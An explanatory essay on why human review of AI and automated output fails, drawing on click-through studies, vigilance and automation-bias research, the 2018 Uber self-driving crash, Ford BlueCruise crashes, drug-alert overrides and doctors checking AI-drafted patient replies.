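# Designing AI systems around the limits of human checking

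## Why people cannot check everything

Human review is a common safeguard for AI output. An AI system drafts a letter, marks up an X-ray or writes part of a program, and a person checks the result before anyone uses it. Companies, professional bodies and lawmakers rely on this arrangement, and it can work well when output arrives slowly and the reviewer has little else to do. But many AI systems now produce far more than their users can read carefully. Most of this output is correct and users have other work to do, so they often check it briefly or not at all, and miss some of the problems a careful reading would have found.

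OpenAI displays a notice below ChatGPT's text box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Users have to guess which answers need checking. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. In one of those experiments, medical students who saw a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no notice.

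### How often people open the sources

Browsing records show directly what people do after they read an AI answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, uses the records of 900 American adults who let an app log the pages they visited. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these brought up an AI Overview, Google's AI-generated summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

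Google dismissed the Pew study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Pew's researchers could also track only the first three links in each summary, and they collected the summaries in April, after the searches. Long searches and questions bring up more summaries, so pages with and without summaries serve different needs. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data with a regression that controls for the wording of the search and each person's habits. The gap in clicking remained, though observational data cannot show that the summary caused it. Many searches also need no check, since few people would want a second source for something like a shop's opening hours.

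Other figures are higher. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* reports that users opened a second source in 38% of AI Overview sessions, and that they scrolled further when the question concerned health or money. In a survey across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of people say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, compared with 19% from a search engine. But only 9% use chatbots for news, so nearly half of those users say they do this, though their actual behavior may differ.

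In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked twelve students, a very small sample, to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even though this was their task, the students clicked on ChatGPT's references only about 12% of the time, the highest rate for any of the nine.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. About half of those answers were deliberately wrong. A web-search button sat below the chatbot, and a browser extension recorded every page that people opened. Sixty-three people never opened a page outside AI tools, while 82 opened at least one for every question. Links supplied by the chatbot made up 1% of those pages. People who trusted chatbots more in general looked elsewhere less, but whether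 an answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference to how much they checked.

Opening more web pages also did not measurably improve people's accuracy. This was a hard test, because Yazan and colleagues had picked questions on which online sources conflict, but the result is still a reason not to count clicks as successful checks.

People may check AI output even less when it looks polished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude. When Claude produced something like a document or a piece of code, users checked facts 3.7 percentage points less often than in other conversations. Anthropic could not see checks outside the chat, so it may have missed valid ones, such as running a program to test it.

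### The capacity condition

Even a user who wanted to check everything would need the time. Checking capacity is the reviewer time available in a period at the depth that a proper check needs. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that must review whatever people submit to them, writes the condition as an inequality. If V outputs arrive in a period, each needs L minutes of review, and C minutes of capacity are available, then proper review of all of them is possible only when

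V × L ≤ C.

If an office's AI system produces 500 outputs a day and each takes 6 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 50 hours. Two reviewers with 6 hours a day each can either review 120 outputs properly (24% of the total) or spend 1.44 minutes on each of the 500. The office would need nine such reviewers to review every output properly, which its own rules may already require.

Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The multiplication is safe enough, but the value of L is doubtful. A proper check has no standard length, so a manager who needs the calculation to give a certain result can always assume a shorter check.

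AI systems might need less review as they become more accurate. The table below shows how this would work in the same office, assuming that the two reviewers pick 120 outputs at random and that a six-minute check catches 90% of the errors in an output.

| Outputs a day | Share with an error | Outputs with an error | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 10 | 2.2 | 7.8 |
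| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 2.2 | 17.8 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1.1 | 8.9 |

In the last row, the system makes errors half as often and produces twice as much. The number of errors stays at ten, but the reviewers see a smaller share of them, so more get through. For fewer errors to get through, accuracy has to improve faster than volume grows.

The amount of work to review can grow quickly. Naito cites an analysis of more than two million scientific preprints in which authors who began using language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. He also calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, an institution that doubles its reviewers and then hires no more will return to its original load per reviewer in only ln 2 / ln 1.3 years, or about two years and seven months. The 30% rate is illustrative, and the load may well level off in a given office. But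 an institution that takes submissions from anyone, such as a patent office or a journal, has little control over how many it receives.

Checking every output briefly may still find more errors than checking a few fully. In the example, full checks on 24% of outputs find 21.6% of the errors, so spending 86 seconds on every output is better only if it finds more than that. How many errors a hurried reader finds depends on how attention works, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s.

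### What rare errors do to attention

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed echoes late in a watch. Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job and published the results in 1948 as *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small jumps, one per second. Twelve times each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteers had to report it. They missed about 15% of these double jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter in the later half hours. This decline in detecting rare signals over a period of watching is called the vigilance decrement.

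Mackworth's watchers detected fewer signals as a watch went on, with most of the decline coming early before it levelled off. Men who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests largely avoided it. Later researchers attributed part of the decline to a growing reluctance to report doubtful signals rather than a failure to see them. A person reading AI-written text can slow down or go back, which Mackworth's watchers could not do, so his percentages do not apply to office work.

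People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures, with as much time for each picture as they wanted. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. People who have said "nothing there" many times in a row start to say it sooner.

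Two years later, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff replicated the effect, then eliminated it by letting people correct their answers. Twenty people each searched 1,400 pictures. Ten of them could not change an answer, and their miss rate rose from 10% to 31% as tools became rare. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 10% of the rare tools. Many of the misses had been slips of the hand by people who saw the tool but answered too fast. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explain much in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

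Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the ordinary queue of a hospital's screening service, where about 1% of cases then had cancer. Six of the service's fourteen radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session.

A check's false-negative rate is the share of bad items it lets through. For the same cancers, it was 30% in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The false-positive rate is the share of good items that a check wrongly flags. It was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The pattern suggests that people who seldom meet a target demand stronger evidence before they report one. But the settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and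 had no patient to protect. Even so, all six laboratory readers found seven of the fifteen cancers that the clinic had missed.

The effect has proved hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but those bursts also raised false alarms. Both results matter to anyone who plans to plant known errors in a reviewer's queue. The evidence on pairs is mixed, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory mammogram task in which two readers missed significantly fewer targets than one.

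People also miss what they are not looking for. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes an experiment in which his laboratory pasted a picture of a gorilla into a set of chest scans. The radiologists were searching for small white nodules, and only 4 of 24 reported the gorilla. A reviewer who knows an AI system's usual faults may likewise miss a new one.

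In all these studies people searched unaided. A reviewer of AI output starts with the machine's answer in view, which introduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In one of the experiments behind the idea, Linda Skitka and colleagues in 1999 had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some students had an automated aid that flagged most of the events needing a response. They missed about 41% of the events the aid failed to flag, while students with no aid missed about 3% of the same events.

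An earlier study by Parasuraman and two colleagues found that workload affects how well people monitor automation. People who had to steer and manage fuel while an automated system monitored the engines often missed that system's failures, especially when its reliability was constant. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. These studies used simulators and simple aids, and following a good aid is often the right decision. But Parasuraman and Manzey found the same tendencies in experts as in novices, and concluded that neither practice nor instruction reliably removes them. A printed notice is a weak form of instruction, so it probably won't remove them either.

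Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* identified the design problem in chemical plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch a system that nearly always works and take over when it fails. Mackworth's results suggest that people are bad at keeping watch, and an operator who seldom runs the plant by hand loses the skill needed to take over. Bainbridge also argued that if designers install a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they look acceptable. This argument closely fits AI output, since fluent text nearly always looks acceptable.

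### Other claims on the reviewer's time

The six hours in the office example were a generous estimate, because reviewers also answer messages, attend meetings and have their own work to finish. If a reviewer breaks off 30 times a day and needs two minutes each time to refocus, that takes an hour, enough time for ten proper checks. Deadlines also reduce checking, but this is harder to see because the reviewer still passes every item and just spends less time on each.

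Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions gave them fewer hours for each application. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners were presumably no less able after promotion, but the quality of their review fell as they had less time.

Pay can also encourage people to check quickly. A reviewer who earns £1 an item makes £10 an hour if she spends six minutes on each, and nearly £42 an hour if she spends 1.44 minutes. A salaried reviewer with a daily target has much the same incentive. Her manager can count the items she clears by the end of the day, but the errors she passed may surface months later in another department, or never. With repetition, quick approval becomes a habit, which programmers who approve the actions of AI coding tools call approval fatigue.

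### When skipping a check makes sense

People often skip checks for good reason rather than out of laziness. A check is worth making, for the person who makes it, when the loss it would prevent on average outweighs the time and effort it takes. That average is the chance of an error, times the chance that the check catches it, times the loss that catching it avoids.

Suppose an analyst's time costs £30 an hour and a check takes 6 minutes, so each check costs £3. Two outputs in a hundred contain an error, and her check would catch 80% of them. If an error gets through, she loses £100 worth of time and embarrassment. The check is then worth 0.02 × 0.8 × £100, or £1.60, to her. This is less than the £3 it costs, so she skips it.

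If the same error also costs her clients £400, the total loss is £500 and each check is worth £8. Over a hundred outputs, she saves £300 of time by skipping the checks, but the errors she would have caught cost her £160 and her clients £640. She and her clients together are £500 worse off, although her decision was sensible given the costs that fell on her.

The answer reverses when the error rate is lower. With one error in 200 outputs, the check is worth only £2 even counting the clients' losses, so skipping it is right for everybody. A rule requiring a full check of everything would waste money in that case, and the people subject to it would probably notice.

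But she seldom knows the error rate. If it is 2%, the chance of 50 outputs in a row without an error is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. A clean run of that length is common, yet it feels like proof that the system is reliable. If she has stopped checking, every run will look clean, however many errors it contains. Naito makes the same point about institutions, which react to the errors they detect and have no count of the ones they miss.

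Wolfe compares this kind of search to foraging. Someone picking berries does best to leave a bush once it yields less than the average for the field, even if fruit remains. A radiologist who followed that rule when reading a scan would serve the patient badly. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues set up the same trade-off on a small scale. It paid participants at a rate of £12.50 an hour, plus ten pence for each correct answer. At that rate, ten pence was the pay for about 29 seconds of work, so for many questions the bonus did not justify a proper search. This is one reason to doubt that the same people would be as careless with a medical question.

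The formula also helps explain the pattern in the review by Blanchard and colleagues. A general warning reminds people that errors happen, which most of them know, but doesn't make checking easier. Source citations do make checking easier, and they had more reliable effects than warnings. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also looked promising, because they show people where errors are likely. In some experiments, explanations made people rely more on the system's answers, whether right or wrong.

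### Mechanical and judgement checks

Taking some checks away from people altogether saves them the most work. For example, a chatbot might draft a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Checking that the letter gives the right flat number, and that the repair bills add up to the total it claims, is mechanical because each check has a defined procedure and a definite answer. Deciding whether the letter is firm enough to get the boiler mended without damaging the relationship before the lease comes up for renewal is a judgement check. It requires an understanding of purpose, context or values, and in this case some knowledge of the landlord.

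Software can run a mechanical check on every output, and it works just as well in the second hour or when errors are rare. In the office with 500 outputs, suppose that reviewers spend four of the six minutes per output on mechanical checks. If software takes those over, L falls to two minutes. Without concentrating any harder, the same two reviewers can then give a judgement check to 360 outputs (72%, up from 24%).

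Mechanical checks make errors too. A program that looks up names in an incomplete register will flag some real names as false. Suppose a checker has false-negative and false-positive rates of 10% each, and 10 of the day's 500 outputs are bad. It flags 9 of the bad outputs and 49 of the good ones. At six minutes each, reviewing the 58 flags would take nearly half of the reviewers' twelve hours, and about five in six would be false alarms. A reviewer who has dismissed several in a row is in the same position as Wolfe's searchers, who missed more targets when targets were rare.

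Opinion is divided on whether to give the checks that require judgement to a second AI system. Naito argues that when a person must answer for the result, approving it because an unverified checker did so certifies something nobody has reviewed. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted other AI tools gave more correct answers overall, but the gain appeared on questions the first chatbot had answered correctly. Consulting other tools made no measurable difference when the first chatbot was wrong.

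## A person watching a self-driving car: the 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. She had to check the software's driving continuously and could not go back over anything she missed.

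The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the driver's seat. The table below follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
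| About 6 | 44 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, not moving, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, not moving, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
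| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | – | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and starts a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the alert because of a right turn, not in response to Herzberg.

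The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, and each reclassification discarded the positions that showed she was moving toward the car's lane.

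The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because Uber's engineers had not included that goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company trained them to expect more.

### The brakes

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up very abruptly. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not signal to her that it had begun. If braking within Uber's limits could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed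 it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Police found in tests that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, slowing by about 20 mph every second. If it had braked fully from the moment the software detected the emergency, it could have slowed from 43 mph to about 23 mph by the time the alert sounded.

Uber added the delay because it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The fear was reasonable. In the previous eighteen months, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, though ordinary inattention may explain many of these. Uber left the operator to tell real alarms from false ones, but she had one second to do so and no way of knowing there was an alarm.

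The car, a Volvo XC90, also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system turned both off whenever it was driving, because Volvo's radars and Uber's worked on the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. When the driver did not react, the simulated car missed her in 17 of the 20 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the range in which Volvo's pedestrian braking worked. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on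 a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Checking whether something solid is in a car's path is a nearly mechanical task, and software in ordinary XC90s was already doing it. Uber switched that software off and relied on a person instead. Uber later overcame the technical obstacles. Before it resumed testing in December 2018, it moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though it had lowered its cars' top speed from 45 mph to 25.

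### The operator's job

Uber required operators to watch the road, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and log unusual events on a tablet. Vasquez had completed the 11.2-mile test loop 73 times in self-driving mode, or about 820 miles. On the night of the crash, the car prompted her to take over once. She switched the system back on a few seconds later, and for the next 19 minutes neither the car nor the tablet required any action from her. By comparison, Mackworth's volunteers had a signal to report every two or three minutes. City records for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian injuries in ten years.

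While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest look away, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap, lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one behind the wheel to watch the road and one in the passenger seat to log events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with the tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars. Logging became easier, but the operator had to look away from the road to do it, and no one else was there to watch.

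The NTSB argued that a second person in the car would have helped keep watch and reminded the operator of the job. Laboratory studies of whether two people monitor better than one have had mixed results, but a colleague in the next seat would at least have seen the operator's phone.

Uber's managers could have seen it too, because a camera facing the driver's seat recorded every trip, but they seldom looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

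Uber could have checked the recordings quickly. If an operator looks down for 34% of a trip, an average of three or four out of ten randomly chosen still frames will show her looking down. The chance that none of them will is 0.66 to the power of 10, or less than 2%. A still frame can't show what the operator was looking at, but three or four like this would have given a manager reason to watch the rest of the recording.

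The NTSB blamed these gaps on an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The ban on phones was part of a larger policy booklet, and operators did not sign it separately. Managers also neglected drug tests that company policy required, including the one due after the crash, although investigators found no sign that drugs or tiredness had affected Vasquez.

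### Who was responsible

The NTSB judged that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the decision by Herzberg, who had methamphetamine in her blood, to cross where she did.

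Prosecutors pursued only Vasquez. Sheila Polk (2019), the attorney for another Arizona county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, she found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but did not explain why. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

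The two sides never agreed on what Vasquez was looking at, and because of her plea, no jury had to decide. Streaming service records indicate that her account played a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If they were right, part of the distraction came from her job. But she had earlier told investigators that she was using the tablet, and the tablet's records were inconsistent with that.

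The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. She knew that Uber banned phones, and she had three weeks of training. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. In a police test at the same hour of night, an officer could see a colleague standing in Herzberg's position from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so 637 feet is a generous estimate of how far Vasquez could have seen, but nothing blocked the view.

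Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". Much of the NTSB's own analysis supports him. The agency cites Parasuraman and Manzey's review, among other research, and concludes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation. Visual Expert, a site on human vision and accidents, argues that the NTSB contradicted this analysis by naming Vasquez as the cause.

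Vigilance research describes people who are trying to watch, but Vasquez put her phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, before boredom on that trip could have worn her down. Still, after 73 uneventful laps, she may well have come to believe that looking away was safe. Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking the rule, which suggests that the job tempted others too. The company could therefore foresee that some operators would break it, though not which ones.

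In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish proposed the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in Vasquez's position, who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had limited control over what it did. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology. Elish posted a first version of the paper in April 2016, nearly two years before the crash in Tempe. An Observer column republished on Memex later applied the term to Vasquez, as well as to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner.

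The term fits the criminal case well, because prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who had not chosen to disable Volvo's automatic braking, delay Uber's or remove the second operator. It fits the NTSB's report less well, because the report devotes far more space to the company than to her. She also had more control than the term implies, since she could have stopped the car at any moment by pressing the brake pedal. Neither her guilt nor Uber's responsibility reduces the other. But convicting an operator does little to help a company prevent the next crash, because the next operator will have the same job. Volvo's automatic braking would probably have prevented this crash even with Vasquez looking at her phone.

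### Cameras that watch the driver

When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The system automates part of the supervisor's job, since tracking a driver's gaze is a mechanical check that software can do for every second of every trip.

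Carmakers now use similar cameras in cars they sell to the public. Ford's BlueCruise steers, accelerates and brakes on approved highways, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel if they keep watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph without the driver or the car braking. The crashes killed three people in the stationary vehicles.

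BlueCruise alerts a driver who looks away from the road for five seconds straight, during which a car at 75 mph travels about 550 feet. In the first crash, in San Antonio, Texas, the driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's central screen. He looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. These glances were too short for him to recognise a stopped car as a hazard, but each reset the five-second timer. Under this rule, a driver could spend 96% of a journey looking elsewhere without an alert, by repeatedly looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing at the road for 0.2.

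The camera had alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but he still looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Alerts can make a driver look back at the road but can't ensure that he keeps watching it.

In the second crash, in Philadelphia, camera data showed the driver facing the windshield throughout the last five seconds. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Ford's system did not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at something held in front of it. She had also been drinking, and Ford had not designed the system to detect impairment.

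Another limit of these timers is that they can sound too late. In Tempe, Vasquez looked down six seconds before impact, so a five-second timer would have sounded one second before it, just as she looked up anyway. A three-second timer would have left her about a second to start braking, by the NTSB's calculation. Either timer might have helped more by sounding earlier in the trip. Seven of her looks away in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, and a supervisor who received a report of each could have called her in. Uber could use the camera this way, but most of Ford's customers can't, because private drivers have no supervisor.

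The Ford crashes also repeat the division of labour in Tempe. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that manages speed, does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars to the sensors, and braking suddenly for a sign endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking remained as a backup, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary vehicle in such conditions, which left only the driver to notice a stopped car at night. Vasquez had received three weeks of training, but Ford's customers had only an owner's manual, which did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

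No one can tell from two fatal crashes how many others the cameras prevented, and the national figures are too incomplete to answer the question. Ford learned of one of these crashes from a post on a message board and of the other from an NTSB inquiry. Tracking a driver's glances over a longer period would probably measure attention better than a single timer. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, already gives its top rating only to cars whose cameras detect repeated short looks away.

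The NTSB asked Ford to do the same in new vehicles, and to make the camera distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. It also asked Ford to require automatic emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, because drivers could turn it off and keep driving hands-free. A recent federal standard goes further by setting performance requirements for emergency braking that cover stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night.

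## Doctors checking warnings and AI-drafted messages

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record. It shows a warning if the patient is allergic to the drug or already takes another that reacts badly with it. This check runs automatically on every order, but the doctor has to judge whether each warning matters, and doctors dismiss most of them.

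*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of them, depending on the study. The reasons they gave most often were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

Many of these overrides were justified. Reviewers who checked allergy overrides against patients' charts judged 63% to 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. For drug interactions the range was 0% to 95%, partly because each research team wrote its own criteria. All five studies that tracked harm to patients recorded more of it when the override was inappropriate.

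*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Over three years, their software produced 24,849 drug interaction alerts, and prescribers overrode 60% of them. The researchers examined eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% of these 496 overrides appropriate. Of the other 158, more than a quarter risked a sharp fall in blood pressure, and about a fifth risked serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can be fatal.

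A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that doctors are careless. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit. Doctors then also miss alerts that could have prevented harm.

Showing doctors fewer alerts can help. In 2018 and 2019, researchers switched nine Dutch intensive care units, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Doctors gave 26.2 such combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the new software and 35.6 without it. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12%. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review covering the trial, reports that patients also spent less time in intensive care. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so part of the benefit may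 have come from adding good alerts rather than removing bad ones.

Hospitals can also make some alerts harder to ignore than others. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the 3,427 prescriptions they flagged, and warnings stopped 54% of 68,341. Reminders interrupted doctors 52,146 times and stopped 517 prescriptions, or 1%. The levels covered different kinds of error, so how hard an alert was to ignore explains only part of the difference. Even so, the hospital could have dropped the reminders and still stopped almost as many prescriptions.

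### Replies that software drafts

American doctors also answer patients' written questions through online portals linked to the medical record. *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations* cites one academic medical centre where primary care doctors each received 8,000 to 15,000 inbox messages a year. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* reports that each additional patient message adds more than two minutes of work. At two minutes per inbox message, a doctor would spend 267 to 500 hours a year on the inbox.

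More than 100 American health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. The software writes a draft from the message and parts of the patient's record, and the doctor can edit and send it or discard it. Nothing reaches the patient until the doctor sends it, so safety depends on how well doctors read the drafts.

Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, according to a summary in PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed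 urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and on average a doctor missed two thirds of the errors. Fifteen failed to flag the child with ketoacidosis. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% believed they were safe to use.

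Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of careful review would have credited those doctors with reviewing the draft carefully.

No doctors in the simulation wrote replies unaided, so it cannot show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft. The doctors also had no real patient to protect. But more than one draft in five contained a planted error. Dangerous errors are probably rarer in a real inbox, so the prevalence effect would make them easier to miss.

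In another experiment, researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Most published work on these drafts uses GPT-4 or older models, and current models probably make fewer such errors. Danielle Bitterman, one of the researchers, said in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* that keeping a human in the loop is essential but "isn't a single solution".

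### Time and workload

In live use, staff don't use most AI drafts. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. On average, they used 20% of the drafts. They spent as long on their messages as before, but reported lower workload and exhaustion in surveys.

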